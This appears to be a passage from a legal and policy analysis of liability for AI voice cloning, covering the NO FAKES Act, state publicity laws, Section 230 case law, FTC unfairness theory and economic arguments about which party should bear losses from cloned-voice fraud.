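Platforms also get a safe harbor if they meet certain conditions. Once a platform receives a valid notice, it must remove the replica as soon as technically and practically feasible and take reasonable steps to notify the person who posted it. A site built around user uploads must also remove later copies that match the replica's digital fingerprint. This fingerprint is a code computed from the file, or an equivalent matching method, that makes mistaken matches extremely unlikely. Apart from these takedown duties, no online service has to monitor its users or search for replicas.

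The notice must identify the speaker and the clip's location, and state that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized and that none of the bill's exceptions applies. An electronic signature is enough.

If a platform removes a clip, the person who posted it may send a counter-notice. Manatt calls this the most significant change in the 2026 bill, because earlier versions gave the poster no formal way to contest a removal. The poster must sign by hand in front of a notary, swear under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, explain why it was, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may, but need not, restore the clip after at least 14 days, unless the person depicted has sued.

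Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice or counter-notice would owe at least $25,000. Failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing misrepresentation.

### Damages, evidence and written permission

The bill sets minimum damages, which a plaintiff can replace with actual losses plus the defendant's profits if those come to more.

| Defendant | For each work containing a replica | For each unlawful product |
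|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per copy or showing, up to $750,000 | $750,000 |

Courts could add punitive damages for willful conduct that involved malice, fraud or knowledge that it was illegal. Labeling a clip as AI-generated would not be a defense. Under a limit the committee added, a company would not be liable for publishing a synthetic voice that resembled someone purely by coincidence if that person was not publicly recognized or the voice had no commercial value. This limit matters to providers that sell invented voices.

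Under the bill, only the person depicted, the rights holder, a child's parent, or a recording artist's exclusive label could sue. The mother in the bail-money call would have no claim. Her son might not have one either, because the bill covers replicas made available to the public, and a call to one person is hardly public. The ELVIS Act's ban on knowingly publishing a voice has the same limit.

Under the bill, people could have a court clerk subpoena an online service to find out who posted a clip. The service would have to hand over identifying information "to the extent that information is available". The bill doesn't require the service to collect that information, so a subpoena might not identify someone who opened an account under a false name.

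The bill's rules on permission also fit poorly with the checks some providers already run. A license to use a living person's voice would be valid only if it was in writing, signed, limited to ten years and reasonably specific about the intended uses. The spoken consent sentence that OpenAI and Google Cloud use is good evidence that the speaker took part, but it is unclear whether a recording counts as a signed document, and the sentence does not describe any particular use. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor that writes about compliance, lists as an open question whether the bill requires affirmative written consent or would accept agreement through terms of service.

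### Which state laws would survive

NO FAKES would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films. It would preserve state laws that existed on January 2, 2025 and cover replicas or products that can produce them. It would also preserve state statutes on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, regardless of date. Byte Back concludes that the ELVIS Act, passed in 2024, would likely survive.

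The bill would therefore give a national provider less certainty than its liability protection suggests. A provider of a general service would be safe under federal law, but would still have to wait for a court to decide what "primary purpose or function" means in Tennessee's law. The cutoff date could also affect states that act later. If a state now passed a law letting speakers sue providers that skipped a consent check, a provider could argue that federal law barred the claim whenever the clone appeared in an expressive work. That argument would be weaker if the clone was used in a fraudulent call.

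### A nurse's voice

Suppose a nurse in Tennessee appears in her hospital's training video. A customer of a general-purpose cloning service uploads the soundtrack and ticks a box saying he has permission. He types a confession to stealing painkillers, has the service generate it in her voice, and posts the clip on social media as a leaked recording. Assume the NO FAKES Act is in force.

| Who | ELVIS Act | NO FAKES |
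|---|---|---|
| Customer | Liable for knowingly publishing her voice without permission | Liable for $5,000, or her losses and his profits if greater |
| Provider | Probably not liable, but the tool clause is untested on general services | Not liable for the clip, because its service targets no identified person |
| Platform | Possibly liable once it knows, unless Section 230 blocks the claim | Not liable if it removes the clip after notice and meets the other conditions |

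The customer could hardly call the clip satire after presenting it as genuine. If the nurse lost her job over it, her actual losses could far exceed $5,000, though she may find it harder to collect from him than to win the case.

Under NO FAKES, the provider would owe the nurse nothing, even though it made the audio, saw the text and held the recording. A complaint from her would not clearly change that, because the bill's liability shield has no exception for a general provider that learns of misuse. The bill also does not plainly require the provider to delete the clone from the customer's account. If the provider hosted the clip on a public page, however, it would be publishing a replica itself, and the rules on notice would apply.

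The platform would have to take down the clip and block matching copies. If the customer generated a new confession with different words, the new file would not match, and the nurse would have to find it and send another notice. The provider could stop him more effectively, at least on its own service, by deleting the clone, but the bill directs her to the platforms where the clips appear.

A consent check would have interrupted this sequence at the upload, since the customer would have needed another trick to get a live reading from the nurse. Neither the ELVIS Act nor NO FAKES requires one. The ELVIS Act might encourage checks indirectly if courts read it broadly, but NO FAKES gives general services no such incentive because it protects them whether or not they check.

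### Free speech and the burden on platforms

Opponents of NO FAKES have mostly attacked the takedown system rather than the tool tests. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms of AI replicas. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns at the committee vote, and Senator Alex Padilla pointed to the obligations on platforms, but all four let the bill through.

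Cruz later gave examples, asking whether the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares, or satire from sites such as The Onion, might break the law, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

The sponsors reply that the bill targets conduct that is already wrong. Senator Marsha Blackburn told the Senate that it posed no threat to free speech and would work against online scams that would be illegal offline. After the committee vote, she said the bill would stop scammers and online predators (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). The House sponsor's office also describes the bill as preserving free speech (Office of Representative María Elvira Salazar, *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

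The bill's text supports its sponsors' account of what is lawful. It would exempt replicas in news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire and parody, as well as fleeting uses, so The Onion should win a lawsuit over an obvious joke. The exemptions would not apply to sexually explicit replicas.

The objection is stronger when it concerns what platforms would do before any lawsuit. A platform that receives a notice about a parody must either remove the clip or judge for itself that a court would call it parody. The bill limits the penalty to actual damages if the platform reasonably believes a clip is not a digital replica, but it has no such limit for a platform that reasonably believes a replica is satire. The platform risks little by removing the clip and could owe at least $25,000 for leaving it up. To ask for the clip back, the poster then needs a notary, and the platform may still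 refuse.

The rules on legal fees would also favor plaintiffs. A winning plaintiff would recover reasonable attorney's fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the plaintiff sued in bad faith, so a satirist could win and still face a large legal bill. The $25,000 penalty for careless notices counteracts this, but someone has to sue to collect it.

The bill would do less against scams than Blackburn suggests. It would help with a fraudulent advertisement that uses a doctor's cloned voice, because the advertisement is public and the doctor can have it removed. It would do much less about phone fraud, for the same reasons that the bail-money victim has no claim.

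### Where the bill stands

The Judiciary Committee approved S. 4591 unanimously on June 18, 2026, and sent it to the full Senate on June 24. On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected. Senator Chris Coons, the lead Democratic sponsor, protested that it was the most finished AI bill available, having gone through hearings, technical work and a committee vote. Raw Story describes the dispute as part of a longer feud over whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI.

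That issue has tied the bill to larger negotiations. In June, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was offering to back NO FAKES, federal age verification and a children's online safety bill in return for blocking state AI laws. According to Raw Story, Cruz told the president that the package had no realistic path through the Senate.

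Tech Jacks Solutions noted that the House bill had not received a committee vote as of June, and no House vote has been reported since. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Unless both chambers pass the bill by then, its sponsors will have to introduce a fifth version.

### Rules closer to a duty to verify

Utah's H.B. 276, as proposed, would require services to verify a person's consent before producing synthetic intimate images of them, which NO FAKES does not require. Such a rule is easier to apply to intimate images than to speech, because a provider can usually recognize an intimate image from the output alone but cannot recognize a scam call that way. A voice law modeled on the Utah bill would probably have to require a consent check for every clone, including harmless ones.

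California's SB 11 would have imposed a much lighter duty, requiring companies that offer tools for creating digital replicas to warn customers that unlawful use could bring civil or criminal liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The warning might have deterred customers who thought cloning a colleague's voice was a harmless prank, but probably not professional fraudsters, who already know that fraud is illegal.

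Byte Back lists Washington among eight states with laws on AI-generated replicas. Washington's SSB 5886 extends the state's protection of personality rights to forged digital likenesses. Like the ELVIS Act's publication rule, it governs how people use a likeness, not what a provider must check before making one.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act directly requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to include a machine-readable mark showing that the output is artificial. Professional users who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is one. The article began to apply on August 2, 2026, though EU negotiators had agreed in May to give systems already on the market until December 2 to add the marks. A platform that receives the nurse's clip as a file could use the mark to identify it as artificial, if the mark survives editing and the platform checks for it, but the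 mark would not show whether she consented.

In 2025, Denmark's government proposed amending copyright law to let people object when others share realistic digital imitations of their face or voice without consent. As under NO FAKES, the right would belong to everyone and would apply once someone shares the imitation.

British campaigners want developers to bear the burden of proving that they had consent. Data protection law in Britain already requires a company that relies on a person's consent to process their data to be able to demonstrate that consent. But a company can sometimes rely on other legal grounds, and the rule does not specify how a provider should check a recording that a customer uploads. In its December 2024 consultation on copyright and AI, the government asked whether the law on digital replicas was adequate but did not propose a duty to verify consent.

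## Immunity and liability for what customers do

The mother in the bail-money call has no publicity claim, but she could still sue the provider for helping the caller or for running its service carelessly. In the United States, the provider would probably invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that shields online services from many claims over their users' content. If a judge accepts that defense, the case usually ends before the court considers whether the provider should have checked for consent.

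### The three conditions for immunity

Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. Judges have turned that sentence into three conditions, and a defendant must meet all of them:

- It runs an "interactive computer service", which covers almost any website or app.
- The claim treats it as a publisher, which usually means blaming it for carrying content or failing to remove it.
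- Someone else provided the content.

A cloning website is an interactive computer service, so the parties would dispute whether the claim treats it as a publisher and who provided the cloned speech. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the content. A company that shares that responsibility with a customer has no immunity for that content.

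Taken literally, "in part" would strip immunity from a site that corrected a user's typo. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, avoided that result in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) by asking whether the site materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Roommates.com made people choose discriminatory housing preferences from menus, so the court refused immunity for those answers. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) explains that the court kept immunity for the site's open box for additional comments because its prompt was generic and did not encourage anything illegal.

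### Who makes a cloned sentence

Most of the older cases involved words that a user wrote and a site displayed. A chatbot is very different because it chooses the words itself. In voice cloning, the customer supplies the recording and the text, and the provider's model generates speech that nobody recorded.

Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) argues in detail against immunity for cloning services. It asks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to act against Speechify, a Florida company that sells text-to-speech and voice cloning. The federation, working with law students at UCLA, argues that Speechify creates the content itself, because a customer who uploads a few seconds of audio does not make the longer speech, which would not exist without Speechify's model.

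This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a provider can be essential to making a clip without contributing to what makes it unlawful. The federation has a stronger argument about the design of the service. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving. Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product did not depend on anything its users posted. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), the same court allowed a claim that a website had failed to warn a user. The federation argues that Speechify's lack of consent and identity checks is the same kind of failure.

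The comparison with *Lemmon* is imperfect, since the bail-money call harms the mother only through what the caller says. It also fits a missing consent check better than a failure to screen text. A consent check works the same way whether the customer plans an audiobook or a ransom demand. The federation complains that Speechify does not screen the text customers type, but a provider could fix that only by reading customers' words and rejecting some of them, which looks like a publisher's decision.

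The best argument for immunity is that the customer writes every word the cloned voice speaks. Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) defends immunity for chatbots against the policy scholar Matt Perault, who regards ChatGPT as a co-creator of its output. That defense is stronger for voice cloning, where the customer enters the words in a text field as generic as the comments box for which Roommates.com kept its immunity. The model processes a ransom demand the same way it processes a novel. The call is a fraud because it tells a particular person a false story, and the customer supplied the story and chose the person.

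The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in a 2024 decision about scam advertisements on Facebook. In Judge Nelson's view, "assistance" to advertisers does not make a company lose its immunity just because third parties could misuse it (quoted in Stieber, 2024).

That reasoning fits the mother's claim much better than her son's. His complaint is that the audio sounds like him, and although the customer picked the voice, the provider's model produced the resemblance. Courts apply Section 230 claim by claim, so a provider could be immune from some claims over a phone call but not others.

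| Claim against the provider | What makes the conduct unlawful | Who supplied it | Likely effect of Section 230 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother: it aided a fraud | The false story | Customer | Good argument for immunity |
| Son: it copied his voice | The resemblance | Provider's model, on the customer's instructions | Immunity doubtful |
| Either: it should have checked consent | The cloning process | Provider | Open, though *Lemmon* favors the claim |
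| Customer: its consent check is a sham | The provider's own statements | Provider | Probably no immunity |

A provider that picks the voice itself, as Lovo allegedly did, has no customer to point to and so has little hope of immunity.

Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* quotes Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, as saying that the law will be no defense for content ChatGPT creates. According to Reason, the law professor Eric Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status without clear precedent. Another lawyer, Jess Miers, told the magazine that it is hard to justify liability when a company has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. Section 230 itself gives a provider with careful checks the same immunity as one with none.

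### Rulings on AI output

On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in northern California reached opposite results in two cases about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In both cases, scammers had used Meta's advertising tools to promote nearly worthless Chinese stocks.

The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* pointed to Advantage+ Creative, a tool that uses generative AI to rewrite and vary an advertiser's message. Judge Seeborg relied partly on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked the tool for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. The tool added lines of its own, including one that promised "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg held that if Meta's tool had written some of the false statements at issue, those statements were Meta's creation and Section 230 did not cover them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's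 AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling.

In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. Judge Seeborg dismissed the case because the tools were neutral and the scammers alone had chosen the lies, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

Neither case involved voices, and a cloning service partly resembles each. The service adds no words to the caller's story, so on that point it is close to *Suddeth*, but it generates new sound, so it is close to *Bouck* on the voice's resemblance to a real person. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, call it unprecedented to treat AI output as the platform's own creation. They think Seeborg could have refused immunity on the narrower ground that Meta materially contributed to the ads.

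Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* case in June. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false statements, the suit was really a securities claim, and federal law blocks such claims under state law. That rule would not apply to the bail-money victim, whose claim does not involve securities.

The closest parallel to voice cloning is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. Users supplied photographs of real people and asked for sexual versions, and the model made the pictures. KQED reports the claim of plaintiffs' lawyers that Grok produced hundreds of thousands of increasingly explicit images of women and minors before xAI restricted the feature on January 8, 2026. Several groups of plaintiffs have sued:

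- Ashley St. Clair, a political influencer, sued in New York on January 15. Baldocchi, in *Defective by Design*, describes product liability as a possible way around Section 230 in her case.
- Three Tennessee teenagers sued in California in March over sexual images made from their photos. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identified that case as a possible test of the immunity.
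- Other people whose photos Grok altered brought a proposed class action in California. In July a judge let plaintiffs proceed under pseudonyms, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September a judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

Those two rulings are procedural and do not decide whether a generative model creates its output or hosts it. In January, Swift (2026) described that question as still open in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*.

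Minnesota's legislature banned AI tools that "nudify" images of people, with fines of up to $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued to block the law. Judge Donovan Frank refused a preliminary injunction in September. He found that the state had concluded that acting against users after images circulate "is not enough" (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). He has not yet decided whether the law violates the First Amendment.

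Providers that lose Section 230 immunity could also raise a free speech defense. If cloned audio counts as the provider's own expression, the First Amendment might protect some of it. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes this trade-off between immunity and speech protection and cites an August 2026 ruling on social media feeds that casts doubt on it. The defense would be weak in fraud cases, because the First Amendment does not protect fraud.

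Companies that only host content remain well protected. In September a California federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in Google's store but allowed an amended complaint, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. Another judge struck down a California law that required platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. So if a customer posts a cloned voice on X, X is probably protected, and the claimant has more reason to pursue the voice cloning provider.

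Defendants also have less chance of ending a case early, because a Ninth Circuit panel held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it immunity. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services will have to fight long and expensive cases before they can appeal. The legal fees could matter more than the eventual ruling for a cloning company as small as Lovo.

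### Whether publicity rights count as intellectual property

Section 230 does not limit "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Copyright and trademark laws clearly qualify. The right of publicity is harder to classify because it comes from state law and protects a person's identity rather than an invention or a work.

In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a publisher of nude photographs sued companies that provided web hosting and payment services to sites that allegedly stole its pictures. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims covers only federal law. The judges reasoned that state laws differ widely, and that a website exposed to all of them would lose the protection Congress intended. In California, where many AI companies are based, that reading bars state publicity claims against services that qualify for immunity.

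The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security-camera photo of Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newscaster, had appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The majority held that the exception includes state laws, and that Pennsylvania's right of publicity is an intellectual property law because it protects the commercial value of a person's identity. Practicing lawyers often classify publicity rights this way. For example, the law firm Wiley, in *Is This Real* (2026), treats publicity rights in a voice as part of the intellectual property framework.

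The split matters only if cloned speech counts as the customer's content, because otherwise the provider has no immunity. If it does count, the choice of court could decide the case. A plaintiff can generally sue a company where it is incorporated, and many American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where federal courts are bound by *Hepp*. *Hepp* would help a newscaster whose clone sells dietary supplements, but it would do little for the son in the bail-money call, because his voice had no commercial value and wasn't used to sell anything. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES bill avoided the split by classifying its new right as intellectual property.

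### Copyright notices and Europe's hosting exemption

Copyright's notice-and-takedown procedure works poorly for cloned voices, because a valid notice must identify a copyrighted work and a voice is not one. If a customer cloned a man's voice from a wedding video the man had filmed, he might be able to send a notice about the video, and the provider might then delete that upload. But the notice would not cover new speech generated in his voice. The procedure also depends on there being a file at a known location, and a phone call made with the cloned voice leaves no such file.

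Copyright's safe harbor is equally narrow. It does not protect a provider from a speaker's right-of-publicity claim, even if the provider promptly removes every recording identified in a notice.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a broader rule that covers illegal content of every kind, so it can cover cloned voices. A hosting service is not liable for information it stores at a customer's request if it does not know that the information is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. The act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what customers store. A company does not lose the exemption merely because it looks for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith, so it cannot cite that risk as a reason not to check.

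But the exemption covers content the customer provides, which includes an uploaded recording but may not include speech generated by the provider's own model. The EU's highest court has also refused the exemption to services that play an active role in the content. In 2026 a Munich court issued a temporary injunction holding Google directly liable for false statements in its AI-written search summaries because they were Google's own content, Techdirt reported in July. Unlike a cloning service, though, Google's system generated its own wording. A provider that lost the exemption would be liable only if national law made it so.

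The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. Villanueva sees this as a model for regulating AI tools built into social networks, but a specialist cloning service would probably be too small for the duty to apply.

### Helping someone else commit a wrong

Even if Section 230 does not bar the mother's claim, she must still show that the provider did something wrong. The Supreme Court has made that harder for services that deal with everyone on the same terms.

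In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the group, which had used their platforms to recruit. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and the companies had treated the group's posts like anyone else's. The justices left open the possibility of liability where a company provides a routine service in an unusual way, or sells products so dangerous that supplying them amounts to taking part. The Court was interpreting a federal terrorism statute, but it drew on general principles of liability that state judges also use.

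A service that clones whatever its customers upload looks much like Twitter in Twitter v. Taamneh. Knowing that some customers must be fraudsters would not be enough to make it liable, but continuing to serve a particular account after the police had identified it as a fraudster's might be.

*Bouck* suggests that a provider could acquire knowledge sooner. Judge Seeborg thought the stock advertisements were so absurd that a jury could infer from their passing Meta's review that Meta knew they were fraudulent. He gave no weight to Meta's reply that software had reviewed them. He wrote that Meta might even have gained knowledge when a scammer typed the request into its AI tool. Goldman objects on his blog that the judge never seriously considered when a machine can be said to know something. A cloning provider also receives the caller's script before making the audio, but a plea for bail money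 is less obviously fraudulent than free stock tips promising fantastic returns.

*Cox v. Sony*, a 2026 copyright ruling, would favor providers even more if state courts applied its rule to voice cloning. Under that rule, a provider is contributorily liable only if it induced infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Cox, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 infringement notices in about two years and cut off 32 subscribers (Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A jury awarded $1 billion, but the Supreme Court held that Cox was not contributorily liable. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but argued, in a concurrence joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, that other forms of secondary liability should survive (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in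 Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

Under the *Cox* rule, a cloning provider could ignore thousands of complaints and still avoid liability, as long as it had not encouraged impersonation. Its advertising would then be the best evidence against it. The Consumer Federation quotes Speechify's claim that customers can "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and objects to its promotion of celebrity voices for pranks. A plaintiff would present both as inducement, although a prank is quite different from fraud.

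### Negligence and defective design

A negligence claim does not require the provider to have known about the particular caller. The mother would have to show that the provider owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused her loss. Courts do not usually impose a duty to control another party's crimes. In *Bouck*, however, Seeborg let a negligence claim go forward because Meta had allegedly done more than fail to act. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida found it plausible that a chatbot's maker owed a duty based on the foreseeable risks of its product, according to Quinn Emanuel. Impersonation is an obviously foreseeable risk of selling voice cloning.

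Her harder problem may be the kind of loss she suffered. Many states apply an economic loss rule, which bars negligence claims for purely financial losses when there is no physical injury or property damage. Seeborg held that the rule did not block the *Bouck* plaintiffs, but he may have misread California law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. If he did, a victim who loses only her savings may have no negligence claim in California, the most populous state, however careless the provider was. Speakers who suffer emotional distress or lose their jobs might have an easier time.

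Product liability often has the same limit on financial losses, but its test for defective design is useful. In many states, a product is defective if the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative that would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost. A live consent reading is an obvious alternative. The plaintiff would need to prove that the reading would have stopped this caller, and the provider could answer that it would also shut out customers who have lost their speech.

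Judges disagree about how far such claims can go against online services. A Massachusetts court let the state sue Meta over addictive features of Instagram because the alleged harm did not come from users' posts (Mondaq, *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*). In December 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed product claims over how platforms handle reports of harmful content, according to King & Spalding (2025), the firm that represented TikTok. A claim over missing consent checks looks more like the Massachusetts case, while one over a provider's mishandling of complaints about a clip looks more like the California case.

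### The Federal Trade Commission's unfairness test

The FTC can act without waiting for a victim to find the right company and sue it. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair practices, and a practice is unfair if it satisfies three tests:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

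The Consumer Federation applies these tests to Speechify's sign-up process, which asks only for an email address. It argues that the process lets fraudsters avoid being traced, and that the people whose voices they copy cannot protect themselves because they never used the service. It also argues that identity checks are cheap, while easy sign-up is only a minor convenience.

The argument that people cannot avoid the harm is persuasive for speakers, since anyone who has appeared in a video is at risk, but a little weaker for listeners, who can sometimes hang up and call back. The injury is harder to prove. The federation relies on its own tests and on national fraud totals that include every kind of imposter scam, so an agency would still have to link substantial losses to Speechify's missing checks. The federation's cost argument is also weak. The federation counts email confirmation as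 an identity check, though an email address rarely shows who someone is, and it does not estimate how many honest customers demanding documents would drive away.

The federation also accuses Speechify of deception, because the company asks customers to read a script aloud but accepted other audio in the federation's tests. Under that theory alone, a provider could be liable for a faulty check but not for having no check. The unfairness theory covers both cases, so it matters more to whether providers have a duty to screen customers.

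The FTC once considered a more direct rule. In February 2024 it finalized a ban on impersonating governments and businesses but left out a provision on companies that supply the means, Legal Dive reported. Instead it proposed a second rule that would cover the impersonation of individuals and make it illegal to provide goods or services while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone would use them for impersonation. "Reason to know" is much easier to prove than the intent that *Cox* requires. The proposal has apparently gone no further.

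The FTC has since reversed direction. On December 22, 2025, it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service it had accused in 2024 of giving customers the means to post fake reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* explains that the commissioners found both legal theories, unfairness and supplying the means to post fake reviews, inadequate and held that the order unduly burdened innovation. According to Casper (2025), *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr*, the agency's view is that AI tools should not be judged on potential misuse. The case against Speechify rests largely on potential misuse, so this Commission is unlikely to take it up.

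State attorneys general are a more likely audience, since every state has its own consumer protection law. The federation tells them that Section 230 lets states enforce any law "consistent with this section". It does not quote the next sentence of the statute, which bars state claims that are inconsistent with the section. An attorney general would therefore have to win the same argument as a private plaintiff over who provided the cloned speech, unless the case is about the company's own checks and promises.

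## Economic arguments about who should bear the loss

Section 230, the *Cox* rule and the limits on negligence claims could leave the mother in the bail-money call with nobody to sue but a caller she can't find. Economists who study accident law judge that result mainly by its effect on behavior. They want the loss to fall on someone who will respond by preventing similar losses at a reasonable cost.

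### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out this approach in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. In *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005), Posner writes that Calabresi saw the main purpose of accident law as reducing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Calabresi would therefore put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented the harm at the least expense.

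When a scammer clones a son's voice and calls his mother for bail money, several parties could prevent the loss. The scammer could do so at no expense, but the police may never find him. The son would have to keep his voice out of every video. The mother could hang up and call her son back, which takes a minute but is hard to remember in a panic. Her bank could delay the payment, but it would also delay many honest ones. The voice cloning provider could ask for a live reading from the speaker before cloning the voice, perhaps for less than a dollar.

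The provider looks like the cheapest avoider of the harm to the son among the parties a court can reach, but this is less obvious for the loss of the mother's money. Mann argues in *The promise of Internet intermediary liability* that the cheapest avoider online is more often the intermediary. That is plausible for checking consent, because every upload to a service passes through one company.

Posner, a judge and an early critic of Calabresi's book, objects that Calabresi called the negligence system absurd without studying how it worked in practice. The same caution applies to voice cloning, because identifying who can prevent the loss most cheaply requires data on what each precaution costs and how often it works.

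### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for private parties who can disrupt other people's misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. He had accountants and lawyers in mind. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such liability:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
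- Gatekeepers lack enough private reason to stop it themselves.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoers have.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Penalties do little to deter phone fraud. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish defendants who cannot be found from defendants who cannot pay, and a phone fraudster may well be both. Lui and Miglionico, in *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, use the Silk Road case to show how much effort it can take to trace an anonymous offender. Several federal agencies worked to catch the operator of that online drug market, an effort few frauds would justify. But when an advertiser clones an actor's voice for a commercial, the actor can sue the advertiser, so the argument for making the cloning service a gatekeeper is much weaker.

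Providers also have limited commercial reasons to screen customers, because the people whom screening protects are mostly not their customers. An auditor who misses a fraud loses credibility with investors, which makes his signature worth less to his clients. But a person deceived by a cloned voice never chose the cloning service and cannot switch to a safer one. Bad publicity gives providers some incentive to screen, but many have still relied on customers' self-attestation.

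Voice cloning providers cannot prevent misconduct as reliably as accountants can. A company needs audited accounts to sell shares to the public, but a customer whom one voice cloning provider refuses can try another or download an open-weight model. Zittrain describes the same problem in file sharing. Grokster, which distributed file-sharing software, lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in 2005, but the loss had no practical effect on the use of such software because newer programs often ran without any central company. Romero-Moreno's *The enforced technical mandate* notes that OpenAI closed its Sora video app in March 2026, while open-source video generators stayed available.

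The cost of screening depends on what the law requires the provider to look for. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who follow a client's affairs closely. A provider that checks consent acts as a bouncer and has to establish only one fairly simple thing. A provider that reads scripts for signs of fraud acts as a chaperone, and it usually knows too little about its customers to do that well. Kraakman's conditions therefore favor a duty to check consent over a duty to detect fraud, as long as enough misusers give up when a service turns them away.

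### When a check is worth its cost

The net gain from checking one clone is

e(1 − s)pL − c

Here e is the share of misusers the check stops, and s is the share of those stopped who then succeed with another tool. An unchecked clone causes a loss of size L with probability p, and the check costs c.

In an invented example, a check costs $0.50 and stops 90 percent of misusers, and one unchecked clone in 10,000 leads to a loss of $15,000. The average loss per unchecked clone is then $1.50. If no blocked misusers switch to another tool, the check prevents $1.35 of that loss, for a net gain of $0.85. If half of them switch, the gain falls to about $0.18, and if about 63 percent switch, it falls to zero.

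Changing one invented value at a time moves that limit:

| Change | Check is worthwhile until displacement reaches |
|---|---|
| None | 63% |
| Check stops every misuser | 67% |
| Check stops half of misusers | 33% |
| One clone in 1,000 causes a loss | 96% |
| One clone in 100,000 causes a loss | Never worthwhile |
| Loss is $50,000 | 89% |
| Loss is $5,000 | Never worthwhile |
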